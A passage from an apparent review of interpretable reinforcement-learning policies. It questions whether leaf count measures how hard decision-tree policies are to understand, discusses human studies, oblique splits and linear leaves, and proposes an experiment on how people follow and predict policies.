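No two binary trees in the rate task had the same number of leaves but different shapes. This gap matters to anyone who works with tree policies, since most of them are binary. The chain and the balanced tree for the fan controller both have eight leaves, but c₁ is 35 for the chain and 24 for the balanced tree. The survey gives no direct evidence on which of the two people would find easier to understand as a whole.

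### Earlier surveys

In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson published what Piltaver and colleagues call probably the first empirical study of how comprehensible classification models are. They asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. The students found trees easier to understand than rules. Larger models tended to be harder to understand, at least in some cases.

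Later papers have cited that result about size in opposite ways. Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, quotes it as evidence that the usual assumptions about what makes a model understandable are not always correct. But a negative correlation between size and understandability means that larger models were harder to understand, which is what most people assume. Piltaver and colleagues cited the study in their 2014 pilot paper to argue that measures based only on complexity are too simple, although the pilot itself found a correlation of 0.95 between leaf count and rated difficulty. By 2016 they were citing the same study for the negative correlation. A reader who sees the study cited for or against leaf count therefore can't tell from the citation alone which claim it is meant to support.

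In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared formats by giving three tasks to business students with no experience of them: classify an example, check whether a model agrees with a statement, and decide whether two models are equivalent. They recorded the students' accuracy, answer time and confidence. The best format was a decision table in which each case matches exactly one entry. Piltaver and colleagues, in the companion paper to the pilot that sets out their survey's design, note that the students were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models.

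The three studies agree on the direction of the effect of size, and their agreement is more convincing than any one of them because they used different people, tasks and models. But Huysmans and colleagues' result on tables suggests that difficulty also depends on how a policy is presented, since a table can state the same rules as a tree and the difficulty still changes. Piltaver and colleagues' comparison of drawn and printed trees suggests the same.

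*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (2023 workshop) reports that modelling users' comprehension significantly improved how well they understood trees and classified examples, including with data on Crohn's disease. Most papers on algorithms still use size to measure interpretability. *Literati* (2026) describes the interpretability of trees as highly sensitive to the depth of decision paths and the number of leaves, then compares trees by their accuracy at each leaf count. On one dataset, its trees with more flexible tests needed 25 leaves to match an ordinary tree with 35. The three reader studies don't show whether people would find the 25-leaf trees easier to understand, because the trees differ in their tests as well as their number of leaves.

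### How far the results reach

Piltaver and colleagues warn against generalizing their results to large trees. All the average ratings were below "difficult to comprehend", so the survey didn't reach the point where people give up. The researchers kept the trees small so that the text would be readable, and argue that people rarely use large trees in practice. Even a limit of 16 leaves, like Vos and Verwer's, is outside the range they tested. Beyond that range, difficulty might keep rising steadily, jump once the tree no longer fits on a screen, or level off because nobody tries to remember even 60 rules, so 120 are no harder. The survey didn't test which of these happens, but the answer matters for pruning, because if difficulty levels off, cutting a tree from 120 leaves to 60 wouldn't make it easier to understand.

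The study's use of a single domain is at least as serious a limitation. Nearly all the features in the animal trees are easy-to-check yes-or-no facts. A control policy is more likely to test whether an angular velocity is at most −0.37, and a reader may have no idea what that threshold means. The researchers recommend confirming the results in domains with many numerical features, such as medicine, insurance and bank loans.

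None of the six tasks asked people to predict a sequence of decisions, and even a medical classifier would leave this out. An agent's action changes the state in which it has to act next, whereas classifying a frog doesn't change the next animal in the survey. Someone can therefore follow every path in a small policy tree and still not foresee that two of its leaves will send the agent back and forth between the same two states forever.

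## When the difficulty lies inside the tests and leaves

The survey's animal trees had simple tests and one-word leaves, so each extra leaf added about the same amount of reading. That isn't true of all policy trees. A designer can remove leaves by putting arithmetic into the tests or the leaves, or by using features that few readers understand, and the smaller tree may then be harder to read than the original.

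### Weighted sums in the tests

An oblique split is a test on a weighted sum of several features. Suppose a car should brake whenever it is four seconds or less from an obstacle, which means that the distance in metres is at most 4 times the speed in metres per second. One oblique split is enough:

```
if distance − 4·speed ≤ 0:  brake
else:                       coast
```

With single-feature tests, a tree can only approximate this slanted boundary by a staircase. For speeds up to 10 metres per second, a staircase with five steps looks like this:

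```
if speed ≤ 4:
    if speed ≤ 2:
        if distance ≤ 4:       brake
        else:                  coast
    else:
        if distance ≤ 12:      brake
        else:                  coast
else:
    if speed ≤ 6:
        if distance ≤ 20:      brake
        else:                  coast
    else:
        if speed ≤ 8:
            if distance ≤ 28:  brake
            else:              coast
        else:
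            if distance ≤ 36:  brake
            else:              coast
```

If all speeds up to 10 and all distances up to 100 metres are equally common, the staircase gives the wrong action in 2% of states. Doubling the number of steps halves the error but also doubles the number of leaves, so an error of 0.1% takes 200 leaves.

| | Oblique tree | Five-step staircase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves | 2 | 10 |
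| Constants in the whole tree | 3 (two weights and a threshold) | 9 thresholds |
| Comparisons to find one action | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Arithmetic to find one action | One multiplication, one subtraction | None |

The oblique tree is easier to understand here because its weighted sum simply means that the car brakes at a gap of four seconds. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) suggests that a very simple support vector machine may be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree. The braking rule fits that suggestion, since a support vector machine in its simplest form is also a single weighted-sum test.

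Most weighted sums have no such meaning. In the pole-balancing task, an oblique split might be

0.2·position + 0.5·velocity + 4.1·angle + 1.3·angular velocity ≤ 0.06

This adds metres to radians, and hardly anyone could tell by looking at the cart which side of the threshold it is on. An oblique test on k features has k weights and a threshold, so an oblique tree with L leaves has (L − 1)(k + 1) constants, while an ordinary tree has L − 1. With four features, an oblique tree with 4 leaves has 15 constants, as many as an ordinary tree with 16 leaves. If both trees are balanced, finding an action takes 8 multiplications in the oblique tree, but only four comparisons and no arithmetic in the ordinary tree.

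Oblique splits also make a path harder to summarize. In an ordinary tree, "speed above 2" and "speed at most 4" combine into a range. Two weighted sums don't usually combine into anything simpler, and every feature in them counts towards the explanation size. The cleaning procedure becomes harder too, because finding impossible leaves now takes linear programming, to check whether all the inequalities on a path can hold at once. In an ordinary tree, a program can find them by tracking the range of each feature separately.

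*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* relies on tests of this kind. Its main theorem is that any flat maze with k rectangular obstacles has an optimal tree policy whose depth grows only with log k. The tree first uses single-feature tests to find which rectangle of free space the agent is in. It then compares the lengths of the routes to the goal through that rectangle's corners, where each length is the distance from the agent to the corner plus the distance from the corner to the goal.

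In the paper's example maze, the goal is at (0, 0). If the agent is at (2, −2), the corners of its rectangle are (1, −1), (1, −3), (3, −1) and (3, −3), and the routes through them take 4, 6, 6 and 8 steps. The best move is therefore towards (1, −1). Comparing the routes through (1, −3) and (3, −1) gives the test

(x − 1) + (y + 3) + 4 ≤ (3 − x) + (−1 − y) + 4

which simplifies to x + y ≤ 0. The short version has fewer numbers to handle, but a reader who sees only "x + y ≤ 0" won't know that it compares two routes. The long version is easier to explain, though it is harder to work out.

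The maze trees are small only in depth. With ten obstacles, the grid lines can divide the plane into as many as 22 × 22 = 484 rectangles, and the construction gives each rectangle outside the obstacles at least one leaf. So the theorem helps someone who wants to look up an action and can do the arithmetic, but it doesn't guarantee a policy that anyone can read from beginning to end.

A reader can check an oblique tree by writing out each weighted sum with its units and trying to name it, as in "seconds to the obstacle". If a sum can't be named, the reader can count the tree's constants as well as its leaves. Training an ordinary tree to the same return shows how many leaves the weighted sums replaced.

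### Formulas in the leaves

A formula in a leaf can also replace many leaves. The fan controller has eight leaves because it has eight settings. If the fan can run at any speed in between, three leaves are enough for a similar policy:

```
if temp ≤ 20:    off
elif temp ≤ 33:  speed (temp − 19) / 2
else:            speed 7
```

This is probably easier to understand than the original, since the middle leaf makes it obvious that the fan speeds up by half a setting per degree. But the formula has only one feature. Suppose a leaf in a policy for balancing an arm applies

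torque = −8·angle − 2·angular velocity

whenever the angle is between −0.1 and 0.1 and the angular velocity is between −0.5 and 0.5. The torque can then be anything from −1.8 to 1.8, so this one leaf pushes the arm in both directions. A reader who wants to know when the agent pushes left can't just look for leaves marked "left". They have to solve an inequality inside this leaf, and in every other leaf like it.

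The range of torques a leaf can produce is a useful check for any leaf with a linear formula. If each test above the leaf uses a single feature, the highest torque comes from setting every feature to the end of its range that increases the result, and the lowest from setting every feature to the other end. If the range includes both leftward and rightward torques, the leaf contains at least two kinds of behaviour that an ordinary tree would have to separate.

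Green and Sheppard's *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* describes trees that imitate a neural network's estimates of the long-run value of each action. Each action has its own tree, and each leaf estimates that action's value with a linear function of the features. To find what the agent will do, a reader has to follow one path in each tree, calculate the value at the end of each path, and pick the action with the highest value. Green and Sheppard say that linear leaves lead to fewer splits than constant ones, "which could make the tree more interpretable".

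A pole-balancing policy can have few leaves and still be complex. The task has two actions and four features, so the policy has two trees, one per action, and each leaf holds a weighted sum with five weights, one per feature plus a constant. If each tree has four leaves, the policy has 8 leaves but 40 weights and 6 thresholds. An ordinary tree would need 47 leaves to have that many constants. Where a leaf of one tree overlaps a leaf of the other, the agent's choice depends on the difference between their weighted sums, which is also a weighted sum. There can be up to 16 such overlaps, each with its own slanted boundary. Even if each tree is a single leaf with no tests, the policy amounts to one oblique split on four features.

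A more complicated leaf can also help the reader. In the maze trees, a leaf can contain the instruction to go to the corner (1, −1). From (2, −2), the agent carries it out by moving left until x is 1 and then up until y is −1. The instruction takes longer to read than "left", but it gives the agent's destination as well as its next step.

### Features without a plain meaning

A test on a single feature can still be hard to use if the feature is obscure. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) repeats an example from Randall Munroe in which a driver is told to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. The instruction is short, but a longer list of turns would be much easier to follow.

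*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) splits interpretability into two parts to deal with this problem. Model interpretability concerns the model's structure, such as a tree with thresholds. Variable interpretability concerns whether people can understand the variables the model uses. A shallow tree has model interpretability but may still split on variables that people can't understand.

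Their application is a policy that assigns unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes. It makes one decision per person, so there is no sequence of actions to consider. They wanted assignments to depend as little as possible on gender and nationality. Leaving out those two features isn't enough, because others, such as past earnings, are related to them. They therefore replaced each feature with the person's rank within their own group, such as Swiss women or foreign men. An earnings rank of 0.33 means that about a third of the group earned less. They then searched for the best tree with a depth of 3.

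A caseworker can't apply a within-group rank of 0.33 directly to a payslip, so Bearth and colleagues translated every threshold back into the original units, separately for each group. For example, if two neighbouring people in a group have ranks of 0.32 and 0.35 and values of 1.5 and 3, a threshold of 0.33 is a third of the way between them and becomes 2. With four groups, one tree becomes four. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, so the translated policy has at most 32. Both forms of the policy have a value of about 17.88 months in work over the 31 months after the programme starts. Bearth and colleagues classify the single tree as not interpretable and the four translated trees as interpretable.

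That is right for a caseworker with one client. Two tests identify the client's group, and at most three more lead to a programme, using facts the caseworker has on file. But someone auditing the policy for fairness may learn more from the small tree, because it shows that people with the same rank in their group get the same treatment. In the four large trees, the different thresholds for each group obscure that principle. The translation also introduces chance. If many people in a group have exactly the threshold value, the policy randomly sends a fixed share of them down each branch, so a reader can't always predict the result for one person.

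The intended reader should be able to find out the value of each feature in a tree and describe a change in the situation that would move that value past the threshold. If they can't, it is worth rewriting the tree with features that meet both conditions and counting its leaves again.

Good names help only to a limited extent. In the survey of animal trees, people strongly preferred meaningful names to meaningless ones. But Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which people used short logical definitions of family relations to answer questions, and meaningful names didn't consistently make them faster. The two results are compatible because the survey measured preference and the experiment measured speed. Renaming a neural network's output "danger" would probably make a tree that uses it look better without showing how the network calculates that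 output.

### Freitas's argument for the larger tree

Freitas argued in a 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible Classification Models*, that a user may reasonably prefer a larger tree with familiar attributes to a smaller one with unfamiliar attributes. Size describes a tree's form, so replacing every feature with a meaningless one would make the tree harder to understand without changing its size. Size alone therefore can't determine which of two trees is more comprehensible unless their attributes are equally familiar.

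Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues summarize give this argument some support. Kononenko found in 1993 that medical experts rejected rules from a decision-tree algorithm because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute, for and against. Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules in which each attribute pointed in the expected direction.

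The third is the 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson that later papers cite in conflicting ways. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, students found larger models more comprehensible on data about labour, a subject the researchers expected them to know, but smaller models more comprehensible on data about contact lenses, which they were less likely to know about. This helps explain the conflicting citations. It also suggests that extra conditions are less of a burden if the reader already knows what they mean.

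All three studies are about what people accept or say they understand, so they are weaker evidence about whether people can use a model correctly. Freitas's argument also doesn't establish how many extra leaves familiar features can make up for. It shows that a tree with 12 leaves and familiar features can be better than one with 8 leaves and obscure features, but not whether a tree with 40 leaves can be.

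### Are shorter rules more plausible?

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short rules more convincing than long ones. They used machine-learning programs to produce pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered the same or a similar number of examples. The rules were about traffic accidents in different countries, the quality of living in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose these subjects because people could understand the rules but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true.

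Their mushroom rules show that a list with fewer rules can take more reading. One program produced a list of 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, starting with the rule that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous. The other list has 7 rules but 35 conditions. Its first rule is that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Both lists cover 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

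Paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada judged which of the two rules in each pair was more plausible, on a five-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. In the first experiment, 258 workers gave 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. The table shows Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

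| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | τ, first experiment | τ, workers who also passed a test on "and" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Participants showed no significant preference for shorter rules on any of the four topics. They preferred longer rules on two, and the correlations for the other two, traffic accidents and films, were not statistically significant.

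Part of that preference may come from misunderstanding "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. A reader who takes a rule's conditions this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it makes it apply to fewer. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that couldn't all be true together. The preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living but remained for mushrooms. However, the harder quiz also excluded more people, 31% instead of 11% for quality of living and 44% instead of 13% for mushrooms. The remaining workers may have been more careful in general, so a better understanding of "and" may not fully explain the change.

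The result for mushrooms comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treats every judgment as a separate data point, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The content of the conditions also mattered. For quality of living, plausibility correlated more strongly with the relevance of a rule's most relevant condition (0.31) than with the rule's length (0.20). A longer rule has more chances to include a condition that people find relevant, so some of the apparent effect of length may be an effect of content.

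These experiments measured something different from the survey of animal trees. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply but implausible.

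Whether a rule is correct is a separate question. In another of their experiments, workers saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). Across all pairs, workers tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference. A rule can therefore seem more plausible because of a percentage based on very few cases.

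If the tree controls the agent, its rules are always correct about what the agent does, although the actions may be bad. If the tree only imitates a neural network that remains in control, its rules can also be wrong about what the agent does. A safety reviewer has to apply the rules accurately to find either kind of fault. Plausible rules might even make faults harder to find, since people have less reason to question a rule that sounds right. The experiments are therefore a good reason not to expect people to trust short rules, but they don't show that longer rules are easier to follow.

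### When size is still informative

Defenders of size measures can reply that these examples compare trees that differ in more than size. If two trees use the same features and the same kinds of tests and leaves, the smaller one should still be easier to read. Fürnkranz and colleagues agree, writing that a shorter model takes less effort to interpret than a more complex one "of the same kind". In the survey of animal trees, the strong correlation between leaf count and difficulty ratings also came from trees with similar features.

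Pruning meets this condition best. Each cut in Ringer and Tokic's method only removes tests, so the smaller tree has no new kinds of test, and the path for any state never gets longer. Their pole-balancing policy with six leaves should therefore be at least as easy to read as the version with eight.

Trees that one method trains for the same task with different leaf budgets usually meet the condition too. But because Vos and Verwer's method builds a new tree for each budget, a smaller tree might test angular velocity where a larger one tests position. A list of the features each tree uses is enough to check for this. Trees from two different methods are also comparable if both methods use single-feature tests on the same features and put plain actions in the leaves.

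A comparison between trees with different kinds of tests, such as the one in *Literati*, doesn't meet the condition. Comparing an ordinary tree with a linear model U-tree, or Bearth and colleagues' tree of ranks with its translation, doesn't meet it either. The same is true of comparing policies for different tasks, even if every test has a single feature. Leaf counts can't rank Vos and Verwer's trees for balancing a pole against those for crossing a frozen lake, because the pole trees test angles and velocities and the lake trees test positions on a grid. For the same reason, a limit of 16 leaves that works well for one task may be too high for another.

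## Testing whether people can follow and predict a policy

The survey of animal trees was about classification, and there is less evidence about trees that control an agent than some papers suggest. Ringer and Tokic write that studies with human subjects have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies, but they cite only Freitas's position paper and Lipton's essay, neither of which is a study of people reading policies. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the advantage of tree policies unclear, because the work it reviews, including Roth and colleagues' algorithm, lacks human experiments.

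Since then, at least five studies have shown policies to readers. None of the five varied the leaf count while holding everything else fixed, so they can't show how much harder a policy becomes to follow or predict with each extra leaf.

### Tracing a pole-balancing policy

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. They had removed the network's activation functions and reduced its weights to two values to make the arithmetic less frustrating. Participants worked out each policy's action in five states, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7.

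The tree and the list both got significantly higher ratings than the network, and people finished significantly faster with them. The order of the times was also very consistent from person to person. The test statistic for time was 26, and the maximum for 15 people and three policies is 30, which would mean everyone's times fell in the same order. When people saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

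Silva and colleagues reported ratings and times but not accuracy, so someone who finished quickly with the tree but got every action wrong would have counted in its favour. People were slightly faster with the list and rated the tree slightly higher, but judging by the published statistics, neither difference is significant.

Silva and colleagues had also trained trees with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves to see how size affects return. Showing people all five sizes would have tested leaf count directly, but each participant saw only one tree.

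### Predicting what a car will do

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) measured how accurately people could predict a policy's actions. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a one-minute video of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each person then watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options and rating their confidence. They then answered the same questions with a description of the car's policy in front of them. Each person got one of four descriptions: a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, an ordinary text, or a modified text with simpler language and indentation.

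One of the measures combines accuracy and confidence:

score = Σ c₂ₙ · δ₂ₙ − Σ c₁ₙ · δ₁ₙ

Here n runs over the four clips, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the answers without and with the description. The confidence c ranges from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone first gives two right and two wrong answers, all with a confidence of 0.6, so the signed confidences add up to 0. With the tree, they get three right with a confidence of 0.8 and one wrong with a confidence of 0.4, which gives 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. Their score is therefore 2 − 0 = 2.

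People predicted best with the tree. In the regression, they got about 1.3 more of the four clips right with it than with the modified text, and 1.1 more than with the ordinary text. On the combined score, the tree was 2.5 points ahead of the modified text, and the program was 1.4 points ahead of the modified text. Yet people rated the modified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, so choosing a format by its usefulness ratings would have led to worse predictions of the car's behavior. On ease of use, only the program stood out, scoring below the other three formats.

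The best format also depended on the reader. People with little experience of computer science scored better on prediction with the modified text than with the tree. The number of leaves people can manage probably depends on experience too, so a limit that suits researchers may be too high for other users.

Ratings can also mislead. Some people saw the car reach the finish line in the first video and others saw it crash, although the policy was the same. Those who saw it succeed had a significantly better attitude towards the description they received, but they didn't predict the car's actions any better.

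The study provides little evidence about leaf count. Tambwekar and colleagues took the tree from a collection written by online workers, who filled in a 15-box template with room for at most 7 tests and 8 leaves. A tree that a person wrote may also be easier to follow than a learned one, whose thresholds and order of tests come from an algorithm. But readers had to judge the positions of the cars from a video, so some of their mistakes may have nothing to do with the tree.

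### Ratings from practitioners

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports a study in which 19 machine-learning practitioners rated policies for the video game Pong from four methods. They rated how well they could tell which features matter, how the policy uses each feature to choose an action, and whether the agent acts for the right reasons. The paper's own trees, written as short Python programs, got the highest ratings on all three. The paper describes the study as limited and recommends including people who don't work in machine learning.

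Asking practitioners to find a fault would have told us more than asking whether they could find one. The paper's Pong policy has a suitable fault, since one of its six tests uses the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. In normal play the two heights are 99.9% correlated, so the mistake does no harm. But the policy does worse in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Using the ball's height instead prevents this drop without affecting normal play. This correction changes one feature and doesn't change the leaf count.

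### A tree with sixteen unnamed features

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, asked 50 people to infer actions from a tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded their answers, response times and trust in the tree. The tree doesn't test anything a player would recognize, such as the distance to a ghost. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, and the tree tests those. One path goes like this:

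F13 above 0.81, F7 at most 1.97, F11 at most 20.08: take action 7.

Anyone can check these three conditions without learning what is happening in the game, so a perfect score on this task would show only that people can compare numbers. Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation. Their LunarLander trees would have suited the experiment better because they test physical quantities. One path, for example, amounts to "if the spacecraft is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02, fire the main engine".

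An appendix charts the answers, times and trust ratings but doesn't give an overall accuracy. The four questions give values for F2, F4 and F12, mostly in the thousands, but the tree they refer to starts by testing F13, so a reader with only these values couldn't get past the first test.

The questions probably belong to a different tree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes an earlier study of the same design, with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning. The paper's Ms. Pac-Man tree first tests whether F12 is at most 14,173. Its left branch then tests whether F4 is at most 2,305, and then whether F2 is at most 6,695. The second of the four questions has F12 = 6,893, F4 = 765 and F2 = 6,188, so it fits this tree and leads to action 7. The 50 people's answers are hard to use as evidence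 about either tree until someone establishes which one they read.

Qian and colleagues print their trees only to a depth of 3, which allows at most eight leaves, but they measured return on the full trees. Someone could follow the printed tree correctly and still be wrong about the policy that earned the reported return.

| Study | Readers | What differed between policies | What readers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
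| Silva and colleagues | 15 | Tree, list or simplified network | Traced five states per policy and rated it |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | 231 | Format of the description | Predicted actions in four clips and rated the description |
| *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* | 19 | Method that produced the policy | Rated policies |
| Qian and Zhao | 30 | Nothing (one tree) | Traced four states and rated their trust |
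| Qian and colleagues | 50 | Nothing (one tree) | Traced four states and rated their trust |

### A two-leaf policy with a five-step cycle

Most of these tasks are about a single decision. Tambwekar and colleagues asked for the car's next few actions, which is the closest any of the studies came to testing whether people can foresee how an agent behaves over time. That is a different skill from tracing a path, and even the smallest trees can make it difficult. Take an agent whose state is a whole number x:

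```
if x ≤ 0:  add 3
else:      subtract 2
```

Starting from 0, the agent goes to 3, 1, −1, 2 and back to 0, and repeats this cycle forever. Neither leaf shows the cycle. Someone who reads that the agent goes up when x is low and down when x is high might reasonably expect it to settle near 0.

The cycle can be much longer without any extra leaves. Suppose the agent adds p when x ≤ 0 and otherwise subtracts q, where p and q are positive whole numbers with no common factor. From any starting point, x eventually enters the range from 1 − q to p and stays there. This range has p + q whole numbers. If they are arranged in a circle, adding p and subtracting q both move the agent p places forward. Since p and p + q also have no common factor, the agent visits every number in the range before repeating one. The cycle takes 5 steps when p = 3 and q = 2, and 47 when p = 30 and q = 17, but both trees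 have two leaves, a depth of 1 and one feature.

In this example, the reader knows exactly what each action does, but in most tasks the next state also depends on the environment, which isn't part of the tree. In an extreme case from Qian and colleagues, a Ms. Pac-Man policy took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single leaf, the lowest possible count. A reader could predict every action from that tree, but to predict where Ms. Pac-Man ends up, they would also need to know the maze and how the ghosts move.

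Even rare mistakes add up over a long sequence of actions. If someone looked up each action of a policy as accurately as people classified animals in the survey (97.6%), and their mistakes were independent, they would get 20 actions in a row right only about 62% of the time (0.976²⁰), even if they never made a mistake about what the environment does in between.

### Why matching most actions is not enough

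An experiment can score readers by the share of actions they predict correctly. Researchers score distilled policies in a similar way, by the share of states in which they choose the same action as the original. Qian and colleagues' results for LunarLander show how misleading that share can be. They distilled one neural network into a tree and also into a logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest one:

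| Distilled policy | Same action as the network | Share of the network's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The logistic regression matched fewer of the network's actions than the tree did, but earned almost twice as much as the network. The network was far from optimal, so some of the regression's disagreements with it may have been improvements. The tree's disagreements evidently did more harm. Qian and Zhao had earlier found similar mismatches between agreement and performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with the original policy in 82.9% of states but performed poorly, while a tree for RoadRunner did better than the original policy despite agreeing with it in only 54.7% of states.

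A copy of the two-leaf policy that differs in one action can do better or worse than the original with the same agreement, depending on what counts as failure. Suppose the copy uses "x ≤ 1" instead of "x ≤ 0". In the five states that the original visits, the copy differs only at x = 1, so the agreement is 80%. From 0, the copy goes to 3, 1, 4, 2 and back to 0. If the agent fails as soon as x drops below 0, the original fails on its third step and the copy never fails. The copy does worse if the agent fails as soon as x goes above 3, because it fails on its third step and the original never does.

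A reader who correctly predicts four out of five actions may still be wrong about whether the agent will land safely, so an experiment should also test whether readers can predict the outcome. Qian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for distilled policies, treating return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one.

### A test of leaf count

A direct test needs trees that differ in leaf count and in as little else as possible. This is hard because a policy with more leaves usually behaves in more complicated ways too. The four-leaf and six-leaf trees for the policy I₃ avoid this problem because they always give the same action as each other. Researchers can build similar pairs of larger trees by putting the tests in a worse order in one tree. Every question about what the policy does then has the same answer for both trees, so any difference in people's results must come from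 how the trees are written.

Matched pairs like these don't resemble what researchers usually compare, so the test should also include a sequence of trees pruned from one large tree, with perhaps 32, 16, 8 and 4 leaves. These trees share their features and kinds of test, but their actions differ. If people find the smaller pruned trees easier but show no difference on the matched pairs, the benefit probably comes from simpler behaviour rather than fewer leaves.

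Studies should also compare tree shapes separately, which the animal survey didn't do for binary trees. They could use the fan controller's chain and balanced tree, and similar pairs are easy to make with 4, 16 and 32 leaves. All the trees should have named features and the same layout.

The test should include four kinds of question. For the two-leaf policy, they could look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
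| --- | --- | --- |
| Single action | What does the agent do when x is 2? | It subtracts 2 |
| Whole policy | For which values of x does the agent subtract? | All values above 0 |
| Future behaviour | If the agent starts at 0, where is it after seven steps? | At 1 |
| Fault | x must never fall below 0. Can the agent break this rule if it starts at 0? | Yes, on its third step |

Before people answer questions about the future, they all need the same explanation of how the environment works and some practice with it. Otherwise the experiment measures who already knows the game. It also helps to ask the questions once before people see the tree, as Tambwekar and colleagues did, to find out which answers people can guess without it. Most people will guess that a car close to an obstacle brakes, for example, and a right guess shouldn't count as evidence that they understood the tree.

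Known faults are easy to plant in a policy. Besides the Pong example, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes a fault in a policy for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine should rescue divers. The game rewards the agent for killing enemies but not for rescuing anyone, so the learned policy doesn't bring the divers it has collected to the surface. Adding one test at the top of the tree, which sends the submarine up, raised the share of cases with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. The test also adds a leaf, so a ranking by leaf count would rate the faulty policy as more interpretable than the corrected one.

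Half of the trees should have no fault, since people who call every tree faulty would otherwise get a perfect score. A simple measure is the share of faulty trees that a reader flags minus the share of sound trees they flag. Someone who flags 80% of the faulty trees and 50% of the sound ones scores 0.3, while someone who flags 60% and 10% scores 0.5.

### What to record, and from how many people

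Accuracy, response time and confidence are all worth recording. Nearly everyone may get the easy questions right and differ only in how long they take, so accuracy alone isn't enough. Silva and colleagues' study shows that time alone isn't enough either. Confidence matters because a safety reviewer who is wrong but unsure can ask for help, while one who is wrong and certain will approve the policy.

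The score that Tambwekar and colleagues used is convenient for summarizing confidence, but it would be a poor basis for paying participants. If a person's chance of being right is p, an answer with confidence c adds c·(2p − 1) to the expected total. Whenever p is above one half, participants do best by claiming full confidence. Someone who is 60% sure expects 0.12 points for saying so and 0.2 for claiming to be certain. The Brier score avoids this problem. Its penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is lowest when c equals p. Participants would then need a confidence scale that starts at 0.

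A useful experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose people answer 90% of the questions correctly with an 8-leaf tree and 80% with a 16-leaf tree. A study needs about 196 independent answers per tree size to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Answers from the same person aren't independent. If each person answers eight questions about one size of tree, and the correlation between their answers is 0.2 (a guess that a pilot study should check), the experiment needs about 59 people per size, or 236 for four sizes. That is close to the number Tambwekar and colleagues recruited. A study with 15 people, like Silva and colleagues', could reliably detect only much larger differences.

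The analysis should treat each kind of question separately and test whether leaf count predicts time and accuracy better than path length, the number of tests a reader has to look at, or operation counts. Based on the animal survey, we would expect path length to matter most for questions about single actions and leaf count for questions about the whole policy. Nobody has comparable evidence for questions about future behaviour. If a chain with 8 leaves were harder than a balanced tree with 16 even for questions about the whole policy, ranking tree policies by leaf count without considering their shape would be difficult to justify. If doubling the leaves made faults harder to find whatever the tree's shape, researchers would have a much better reason to keep trees small than they have now.

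## What to report beside the leaf count

Few research teams can run an experiment with more than 200 readers for the trees they report, so researchers have looked for other measures that a program can compute, and some now use language models in place of readers. Several of these measures add information to the leaf count, but for ordinary trees others are just the leaf count or path length in different units.

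### Time and size as a Python program

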